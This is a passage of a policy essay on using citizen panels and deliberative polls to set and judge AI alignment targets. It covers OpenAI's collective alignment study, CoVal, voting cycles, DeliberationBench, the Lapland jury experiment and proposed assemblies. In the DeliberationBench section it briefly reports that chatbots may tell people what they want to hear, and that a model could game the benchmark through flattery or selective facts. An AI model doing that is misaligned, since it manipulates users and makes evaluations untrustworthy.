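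People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, two random rankings would agree half the time. The ranking model had also trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' regardless of what the Spec said. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

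Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company adopted a change on political content for broad audiences but declined changes on erotica and on political content tailored to individuals.

The reviewers were right to consider dangers that participants couldn't see by judging one answer at a time, such as the use of permissive rules for mass manipulation. But OpenAI could have explained these dangers to the participants and asked them again, and it didn't check the final proposals with them. OpenAI also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others.

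#### The 2026 follow-up

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same participants to study the reasons behind their rankings. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The researchers published this full set and a shorter one with at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

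Making the criteria compatible removes some of the disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full set is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another is to include relevant Islamic context. The short set omits both but recommends simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short set often reflects the dominant views among participants.

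In a later test with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would pick the preferred answer 50% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs of answers, so the criteria predict the group's average preference better than they predict individual members' preferences. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria as a way to diagnose a model's behavior and don't report using them to change a model.

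OpenAI recently trained models to show a set of beneficial traits, which it called a starting point. It said that deciding which values AI should ultimately have requires deliberation across society.

None of these projects gave participants scenarios of the future, and only Konya and colleagues combined teaching material with an exchange of views. Most of the results are closer to those of an ordinary survey than to what people might think after a futures workshop or a deliberative poll. The November 2025 forum on AI agents included a briefing and long discussions, but someone would still have to turn its ratings into rules.

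### When majorities run in a circle

Even if nobody rewords or filters anything, a group's preferences may not add up to a single answer. Suppose a panel has three options for more powerful AI: pause development, license the companies that do it, or proceed without new restrictions. Three camps of equal size rank them as follows:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
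| A | Pause | License | Proceed |
| B | License | Proceed | Pause |
| C | Proceed | Pause | License |

Members of Camp C might think that licenses would let a few large companies control the industry, and that this would be worse than having no new AI.

Camps A and C prefer pausing to licensing, A and B prefer licensing to proceeding, and B and C prefer proceeding to pausing. Whichever option the panel chooses, two-thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative.

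Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore decide the result. If the panel first votes between pausing and licensing, pausing wins and then loses to proceeding. If it starts with licensing against proceeding, licensing wins and then loses to pausing. If it starts with proceeding against pausing, proceeding wins and then loses to licensing.

Scoring the options doesn't solve the problem. Hitzig and colleagues combine people's rankings by averaging each option's position, and here all three options average 2. A developer who saw only these equal scores might think the panel had no strong feelings.

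#### How discussion can break the circle

Discussion can prevent such a circle without making people agree. The options, from strictest to least strict, are pause, license and proceed. A person's ranking is single-peaked if options rank lower the further they are from the favorite in either direction. Camps A and B have single-peaked rankings, but C doesn't, because it puts the middle option last.

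Suppose camp C hears how a license could protect small companies, and now ranks proceeding first, licensing second and pausing third. Licensing then beats pausing with the votes of B and C, and it beats proceeding with the votes of A and B. The majority preferences no longer form a circle, although all three camps still have the same first choices. More generally, majority preferences can't form a circle if everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line.

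In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested this idea with data from deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along one shared line. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to 100%. In the polls, it tended to rise after deliberation, and it rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Growing agreement didn't explain the increase.

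The effect on AI policy could be smaller now than it would have been a few years ago, because AI has become a prominent issue. Discussion could also raise a second question, such as how much power a few companies should have, which would make it harder to order the options along a single scale.

It isn't clear how often public preferences about AI form a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey found no cycle among mandatory standards, a ban and no regulation. OpenAI has published the rankings from its 2025 study, so researchers could check those for cycles too.

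### Using deliberative polls to judge AI

A developer can also use deliberation to test a model it has already trained. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use opinion changes in past deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people. They consider a chatbot's influence more likely to be beneficial if it moves users' opinions in the same direction as a balanced deliberation did. If it moves them in another direction, someone should investigate.

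The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. One was the American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and the other three covered political subjects such as taxes, energy and voting. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of 12 topics and one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model for an average of ten minutes, while the control group talked to the model about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic before and after the conversation.

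For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two were positively related, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). They found no such relationship in the control group, so simply chatting with an AI or answering the survey twice probably doesn't explain the result. But the control group had only about 85 people per topic, so a weak relationship could have gone undetected. The six models had similar effects.

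The AI conversations didn't reduce polarization as the polls did. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale in the polls, but was almost unchanged (+0.03) after the AI conversations. The overall spread of opinion increased slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, whereas participants in a deliberative poll often disagree with each other. They didn't test this explanation.

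The benchmark assumes that a deliberative poll changes people's minds legitimately. Hewitt and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that participants hear opposing views and balanced information and change their minds for reasons they accept. People who disagree about taxes could still agree that this process is fair. But Hewitt and colleagues concede that someone has to choose what goes into the briefing, and that no choice is completely neutral.

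The standard is also less reliable than a single number for each proposal suggests. The American part of Meta's forum provided only weak evidence that deliberation had changed opinions, so deliberation may not have caused some of the changes in the benchmark. The match with the AI conversations is some evidence that other changes were real, because pure noise wouldn't produce that match. The benchmark's tax and benefit proposals come from the 2019 America in One Room poll, where participants' average position on the economy had almost returned to its starting point ten months later. A chatbot could therefore score well by matching a change that didn't last.

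Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match the benchmark. It records which way people's opinions moved and by how much, but not why. A model that learned to produce those changes through flattery or selective facts could score as well as one that gave people good reasons.

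## Whether such a target would be legitimate

An alignment target is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, including those who would have written it differently. A company can write a target without asking the public anything. The argument that a deliberating panel would give the target more authority has five premises:

1. The panel represents the people whom the target affects.
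2. Its members changed their views for good reasons.
3. Their new views are stable.
4. People who did not attend have reason to accept the result.
5. Whoever commissioned the panel will act on it.

A panel that fails one of these criteria can still give useful advice, but it has a weaker claim to decide for everyone else.

### Who counts as affected

A chatbot's rules apply wherever people use it. Everyone who contributed to Anthropic's public constitution was American, but a panel of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to the world's population would include about 40 Americans. Such a panel might well write a different constitution.

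A small panel can also miss small groups entirely. If 5% of a county's residents use a wheelchair, a random panel of 40 has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Organizers can reserve seats for wheelchair users, but not for every group that might see a question differently. People who accept an invitation differ from those who decline, and many drop out later, as happened in Meta's 2023 forum.

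The best reply is to compare such panels with whoever would decide otherwise. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, opposes giving them the power to decide, but in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) she accepts that their members represent the people better than judges, experts or political elites do. They surely represent the people better than an AI company's staff, too. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, points out that nobody elected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to decide which harms the world should accept in return for AI's benefits. An imperfect panel could improve on that, but being more representative than a company's leadership would not be enough to give it the right to bind people.

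### Good reasons and lasting views

James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, thinks outsiders can often see why a panel changed its mind. In 2011, Japan's government was considering a pension system in which each worker would have a personal fund. Support for the idea fell from 69% to 29% during a deliberative poll. According to Fishkin, participants had realized that they would bear the investment risk themselves. Someone who wasn't there can check whether that reason applies to them.

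But a reason can be clear and still be one-sided. The Dublin jurors who turned against an incinerator could presumably have explained why, even though the city council had refused to present the case for it. Publishing a panel's reasons lets critics point out what it missed, but this improves the result only if the panel meets again to consider the criticism.

Most of the shifts in participants' policy views in Fishkin's Dallas poll had faded after ten months. A developer could allow for this by having each rule lapse after a year or two unless a new panel renews it.

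### Do outsiders have to defer blindly?

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Fishkin defends it by arguing that a good random sample starts out with the same opinions as the public, so its opinions after deliberation show what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to deliberate.

Most people never get that opportunity, so ordinary polls mainly record reactions to headlines. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, likewise thinks polls give only broad indications of how the public may judge different proposals. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Fishkin argues that nobody would convict a defendant on a vote the jury took before the trial, and would want to know how many people still favored a pause after hearing about its possible drawbacks.

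Lafont replies that this combines two conflicting claims, that the panel mirrors the public and that deliberation filters out ill-informed opinions. The more of these opinions deliberation filters out, the less the panel resembles the public afterwards. If a panel's authority comes from better-informed judgment, a group of specialists might deserve more authority, but if it comes from resembling the public, the panel loses it when its members change their minds.

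In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) rejects blind deference, in which people have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would make themselves with the relevant information. Choosing a candidate by tossing a coin is blind, but people who know nothing about an issue can follow an organization that shares their values without deferring blindly. A representative panel, however, includes people with opposing values. Those in the minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion, and an outsider might have agreed with them.

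What a panel publishes may affect whether deferring to it is blind. Suppose 60% of a panel approves of AI agents that advise families on end-of-life care. Religious members make up a fifth of the panel, and 30% of them approve, compared with 67.5% of everyone else (all figures are invented). An outsider who knows only the overall result, and has no idea which side they would take, should expect a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. That is a weak reason to defer, so Lafont goes slightly too far in saying that outsiders have no more reason to identify with the majority than with the minority. But a religious outsider who sees the breakdown should expect a 70% chance of disagreeing with the majority. Publishing the breakdown therefore gives some people a better reason to accept the result and others a reason to resist it. In a panel of 40, however, the figure for religious members would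 be based on only eight people.

Fishkin also replies that society has to decide somehow, and if a majority is going to prevail, it should be a well-informed one. His long-term solution is to let everybody deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which citizens would get a stipend to meet in small groups and question experts. Automated moderators could make the holiday cheaper, but no country has tried it.

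Lafont would rather use panels to reopen arguments. If a panel comes to support a minority view, that view's supporters can challenge the majority to explain why well-informed citizens disagree with it, but the public still decides. Lafont also warns against asking people without an opinion to vote as the panel did. If their votes raised support for a proposal from 65% to 80%, its opponents would look more isolated than they were.

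This objection is especially serious for a company's alignment target. When a government adopts a panel's recommendation, voters can punish the government at the next election. Users of a chatbot can switch to another one, but people whose employer, bank or hospital uses the chatbot often can't.

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that alignment requires fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than the discovery of the one true morality. By that standard, a 60% majority would not be enough if the other 40% had good grounds to reject the principle. Rules that count support within each group, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects used in different forms, come closer to this standard than simple majority rule does.

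Principles that everyone could endorse on reflection present two difficulties. They tend to be too vague to settle particular cases. They also rely on the agreement of a hypothetical public, as Fishkin's argument does, whereas Lafont wants the actual public to be convinced.

### What readers in Lapland learned from a jury

An experiment in Lapland, in northern Finland, offers some evidence on whether a panel's arguments can convince people who weren't there, though it was about forests instead of AI. In November 2022, a citizens' jury of 33 randomly selected residents heard experts and spent two weekends discussing how to use the region's forests in light of climate change. Its statement described the situation and the main problems, and gave ten recommendations with reasons. Some of the recommendations were controversial, such as restrictions on logging young forests.

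About four months later, Leino, Jäske and Setälä randomly assigned other adults in Lapland to read the statement, a real news story about the jury, or nothing (*Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments*, 2025). Everyone then answered a survey. The table shows average scores for the 851 people in the analysis, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Read the statement | Read the news story | Read nothing |
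|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to nine factual questions | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Importance of climate change in forest planning | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Favorable view of current forest policy | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Confidence in understanding and influencing forest policy | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

People who read the statement knew more, but their attitudes weren't significantly different. They scored about half a question higher out of nine, and more than half of that gain came from a single question about how much forest the state owns. Leino and colleagues say the texts directly answered three of the questions, but this wasn't one of them, so it is unclear how the statement helped.

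The researchers also removed 72 of the 423 people in the control group because they had already read the statement or heard of the jury. If those people were unusually well informed, removing them made the gain look a little larger.

The news story had worse effects. About 20% of its readers were certain of the wrong answer when asked whether young forests are the best carbon stores, compared with 10% of the control group. The story's readers also viewed current forest policy less favorably. The story covered three controversial recommendations and left out the jury's account of the wider situation. It also mentioned that forestry professionals had criticized the legislation, and that criticism may have influenced readers more than the jury did.

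Leino and colleagues suggest that the full statement was so balanced that readers on all sides found something to agree with. Many readers also already supported climate-friendly forestry, which left less room for change. Lafont might be encouraged that people learned something and still made up their own minds, but the result is discouraging for a company that hopes a panel will persuade the public to accept its target.

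However, the experiment doesn't directly test the fourth premise. The survey measured approval of Lapland's forest policy, not whether readers thought the jury had a right to speak for them or whether they would accept a recommendation they disliked. Researchers could ask both questions in a similar experiment on AI, after showing people a panel's proposed rule for a chatbot, with or without the panel's reasons. The experiment should also include a news story, because far more people will see a headline about an AI panel than will read its report.

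### Who sets the agenda

A sponsor can steer a panel by choosing the question, without interfering in the discussion. In the Brussels jury on sharing out electricity, facilitators discouraged jurors from asking whether AI should do the job at all. A sponsor can also steer the result by choosing the options. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but most also preferred mandatory standards to a ban. A sponsor could therefore report either support for a ban or opposition to one, depending on which alternative it offered.

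Advocates who sponsor an assembly can have an interest in the answer, just as companies can. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, predicts that AI safety won't come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares this to a world climate assembly in the early 1970s, which might have treated air pollution as important and climate change as a problem for later. People might then have cited its conclusion for decades. Anyone who believes this has a strong motive to get catastrophic risk onto the agenda. That is a legitimate aim, since leaving a risk out is also a choice. But an advocate who also chose the speakers could repeat the Harvard book talk with a more representative audience.

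The scenario is another way to steer people in a futures workshop. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes two recent forecasts for assuming that a small number of people will make the decisions. One forecast treats the public as a population to protect, and the other as an audience to mobilize. Participants who started from either forecast might discuss which leaders should act without asking whether the public should have a say.

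Organizers have several safeguards, each with a gap:

| Safeguard | How the result could still be steered |
|---|---|
| Outside experts check the briefing | The sponsor chooses the subject of the briefing |
| Opposing sides choose their own witnesses | One side refuses to come or argues badly |
| Participants can add questions and reject every option | Organizers decide which additions are practical |
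| An independent body runs the panel | It depends on the sponsor for its next contract |
| Organizers publish all materials and votes | Critics find the problem after the sponsor has acted |

In one mini-public, researchers found that two of the organizer's choices, the experts' fields and the order in which they spoke, had only a limited influence. This suggests that small differences between expert panels may not matter much, but it doesn't show what happens when a whole side of the argument is missing.

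The most direct check is to try to steer the panel. Organizers could randomly give half the participants a briefing and scenario from an AI company and the other half versions from its critics. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the choice of sponsor would matter less. With 250 people in each half and support near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 9 percentage points. With 20 in each half, it is about 31 points, so an assembly of 40 could be steered a long way without the test detecting it. Discussion within groups would widen both margins.

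Even with this test, the sponsor would still set the question. Giving participants time at the start to change it, and money that the sponsor can't withdraw, would limit the sponsor's control more than another round of fact-checking would.

### Will anyone act on the result?

OpenAI's 2025 study suggested changes, and the company's staff decided which ones to adopt. A company that chooses this way can accept only the recommendations it likes and still advertise the target as the public's. To prevent that, it could promise, before the panel meets, to either adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

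A firmer promise can make the agenda worse, because a company that must obey a panel will ask only questions whose answers it can accept. It also makes Lafont's objection more pressing. Few outsiders will resent a panel that only gives an opinion, but they have more reason to complain if that opinion automatically becomes a rule.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He objects that the idea doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy. A company hardly needs a public mandate to choose how its chatbot formats a recipe, for instance. He also argues that wide participation duplicates existing institutions and uses a lot of resources.

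The duplication argument is convincing where an elected government already has a capable AI regulator, but much weaker where a few companies write the rules themselves, as they do with alignment targets. Participation alone wouldn't fix that, because people also need some control over what happens to their recommendations. An elected legislature may be better placed than a company to give them that control.

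### Three current proposals

The most modest of three recent efforts is local. After a radio report in August 2025 that some local governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies, Snohomish County asked residents how its government should use the technology. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental effects of data centers, as well as ways AI could make services more efficient. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, which suggests they weren't simply endorsing whatever was proposed. The work took over 1,000 hours, or about 25 per person, which is feasible for one county policy but not for every decision about AI.

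The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, and the Global AI Dialogues, which ran the futures workshops in six countries. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next United Nations dialogue on AI governance, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Local assemblies might reach people who would never join a global panel. But communities that volunteer may not be typical of those that don't, and their conclusions will be hard to combine if each discusses a different question.

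Landemore and Tang have the most ambitious plan, a global assembly on the pace of the most advanced AI. Landemore had earlier urged the World Economic Forum to back a permanent global citizens' assembly on climate and AI. The new essay argues that AI companies and governments are in a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will give up if they expect the others to. Some invented payoffs show how this works for one company with one rival:

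| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so it should slow down only if *p* is above 75%. With five rivals who decide independently and must all slow down, it would need to be about 94.4% sure of each one (0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75), so cooperation can fail even though nobody wants to race.

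Landemore and Tang conclude that the participants need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what each participant is doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators inside the companies can do some of the checking, but they can't reassure a rival government if the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. An independent assembly could set those thresholds, since how much risk to accept is a question of values, and specialists could check whether anyone had crossed them.

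The plan depends on the payoffs. If racing against a rival who slows down were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, so assurance alone would not persuade it to slow down. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone. A government may agree if it puts the chance of ruin at 20%, but perhaps not if it puts it at 0.12%, the median skeptic's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust the assembly, and each would have reason to suspect the other of influencing the assembly's experts.

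| Proposal | Scope | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County's assembly | One county government's use of AI | Recommends policies to elected officials |
| Citizens' Track on AI | Local decisions and international AI governance | Seeks a hearing for citizens |
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | The pace of the most advanced AI worldwide | Would set the pace, if companies and governments complied |

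Accountability weakens as an assembly's scope grows. Snohomish voters can remove officials who adopt or ignore the recommendations, but there is no worldwide electorate that could overrule a global assembly.

### Advising, constraining and deciding

A panel can have authority over some questions and not others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another forum post, argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values and acceptable levels of risk, but not to diagnosing a technical failure, which takes specialist knowledge and speed. An assembly could also set limits on emergency action in advance, let officials act within them, and later review whether officials kept to them. If AI agents attacked a hospital, for example, officials might have permission to shut down a company's agents for 72 hours, but would need new authority to go further.

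How much evidence a panel needs depends on what happens if it is wrong:

| Role | Example | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Recommending that an agent ask before each payment | A representative sample, a balanced briefing and published reasons, plus a control group if anyone claims that deliberation changed opinion |
| Constraining | Setting the highest risk of a break-in at which a company may release an agent | All of that, plus a similar result from a second panel with a different briefing, and a follow-up months later |
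| Deciding | Writing a rule that goes straight into the alignment target | All of that, plus evidence that people outside understand the arrangement and would accept results they dislike |

An adviser's mistakes do little harm because someone else can reject the advice. An enforced limit is harder to undo. If it is too loose, it could let a dangerous agent into hospitals, and if it is too strict, it could keep out an agent that would have saved patients. Before anyone enforces a limit, organizers should therefore find out whether a second panel would set roughly the same one.

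Evidence alone isn't enough to justify letting a panel decide. Even if ten panels agreed and their views lasted for years, Lafont could still object that nobody outside the panels had authorized them to decide. A legislature could partly answer that objection by creating the panel in law, defining its powers and keeping the right to overturn its decisions. A company can't authorize a panel on the public's behalf by itself, however carefully it recruits the members.
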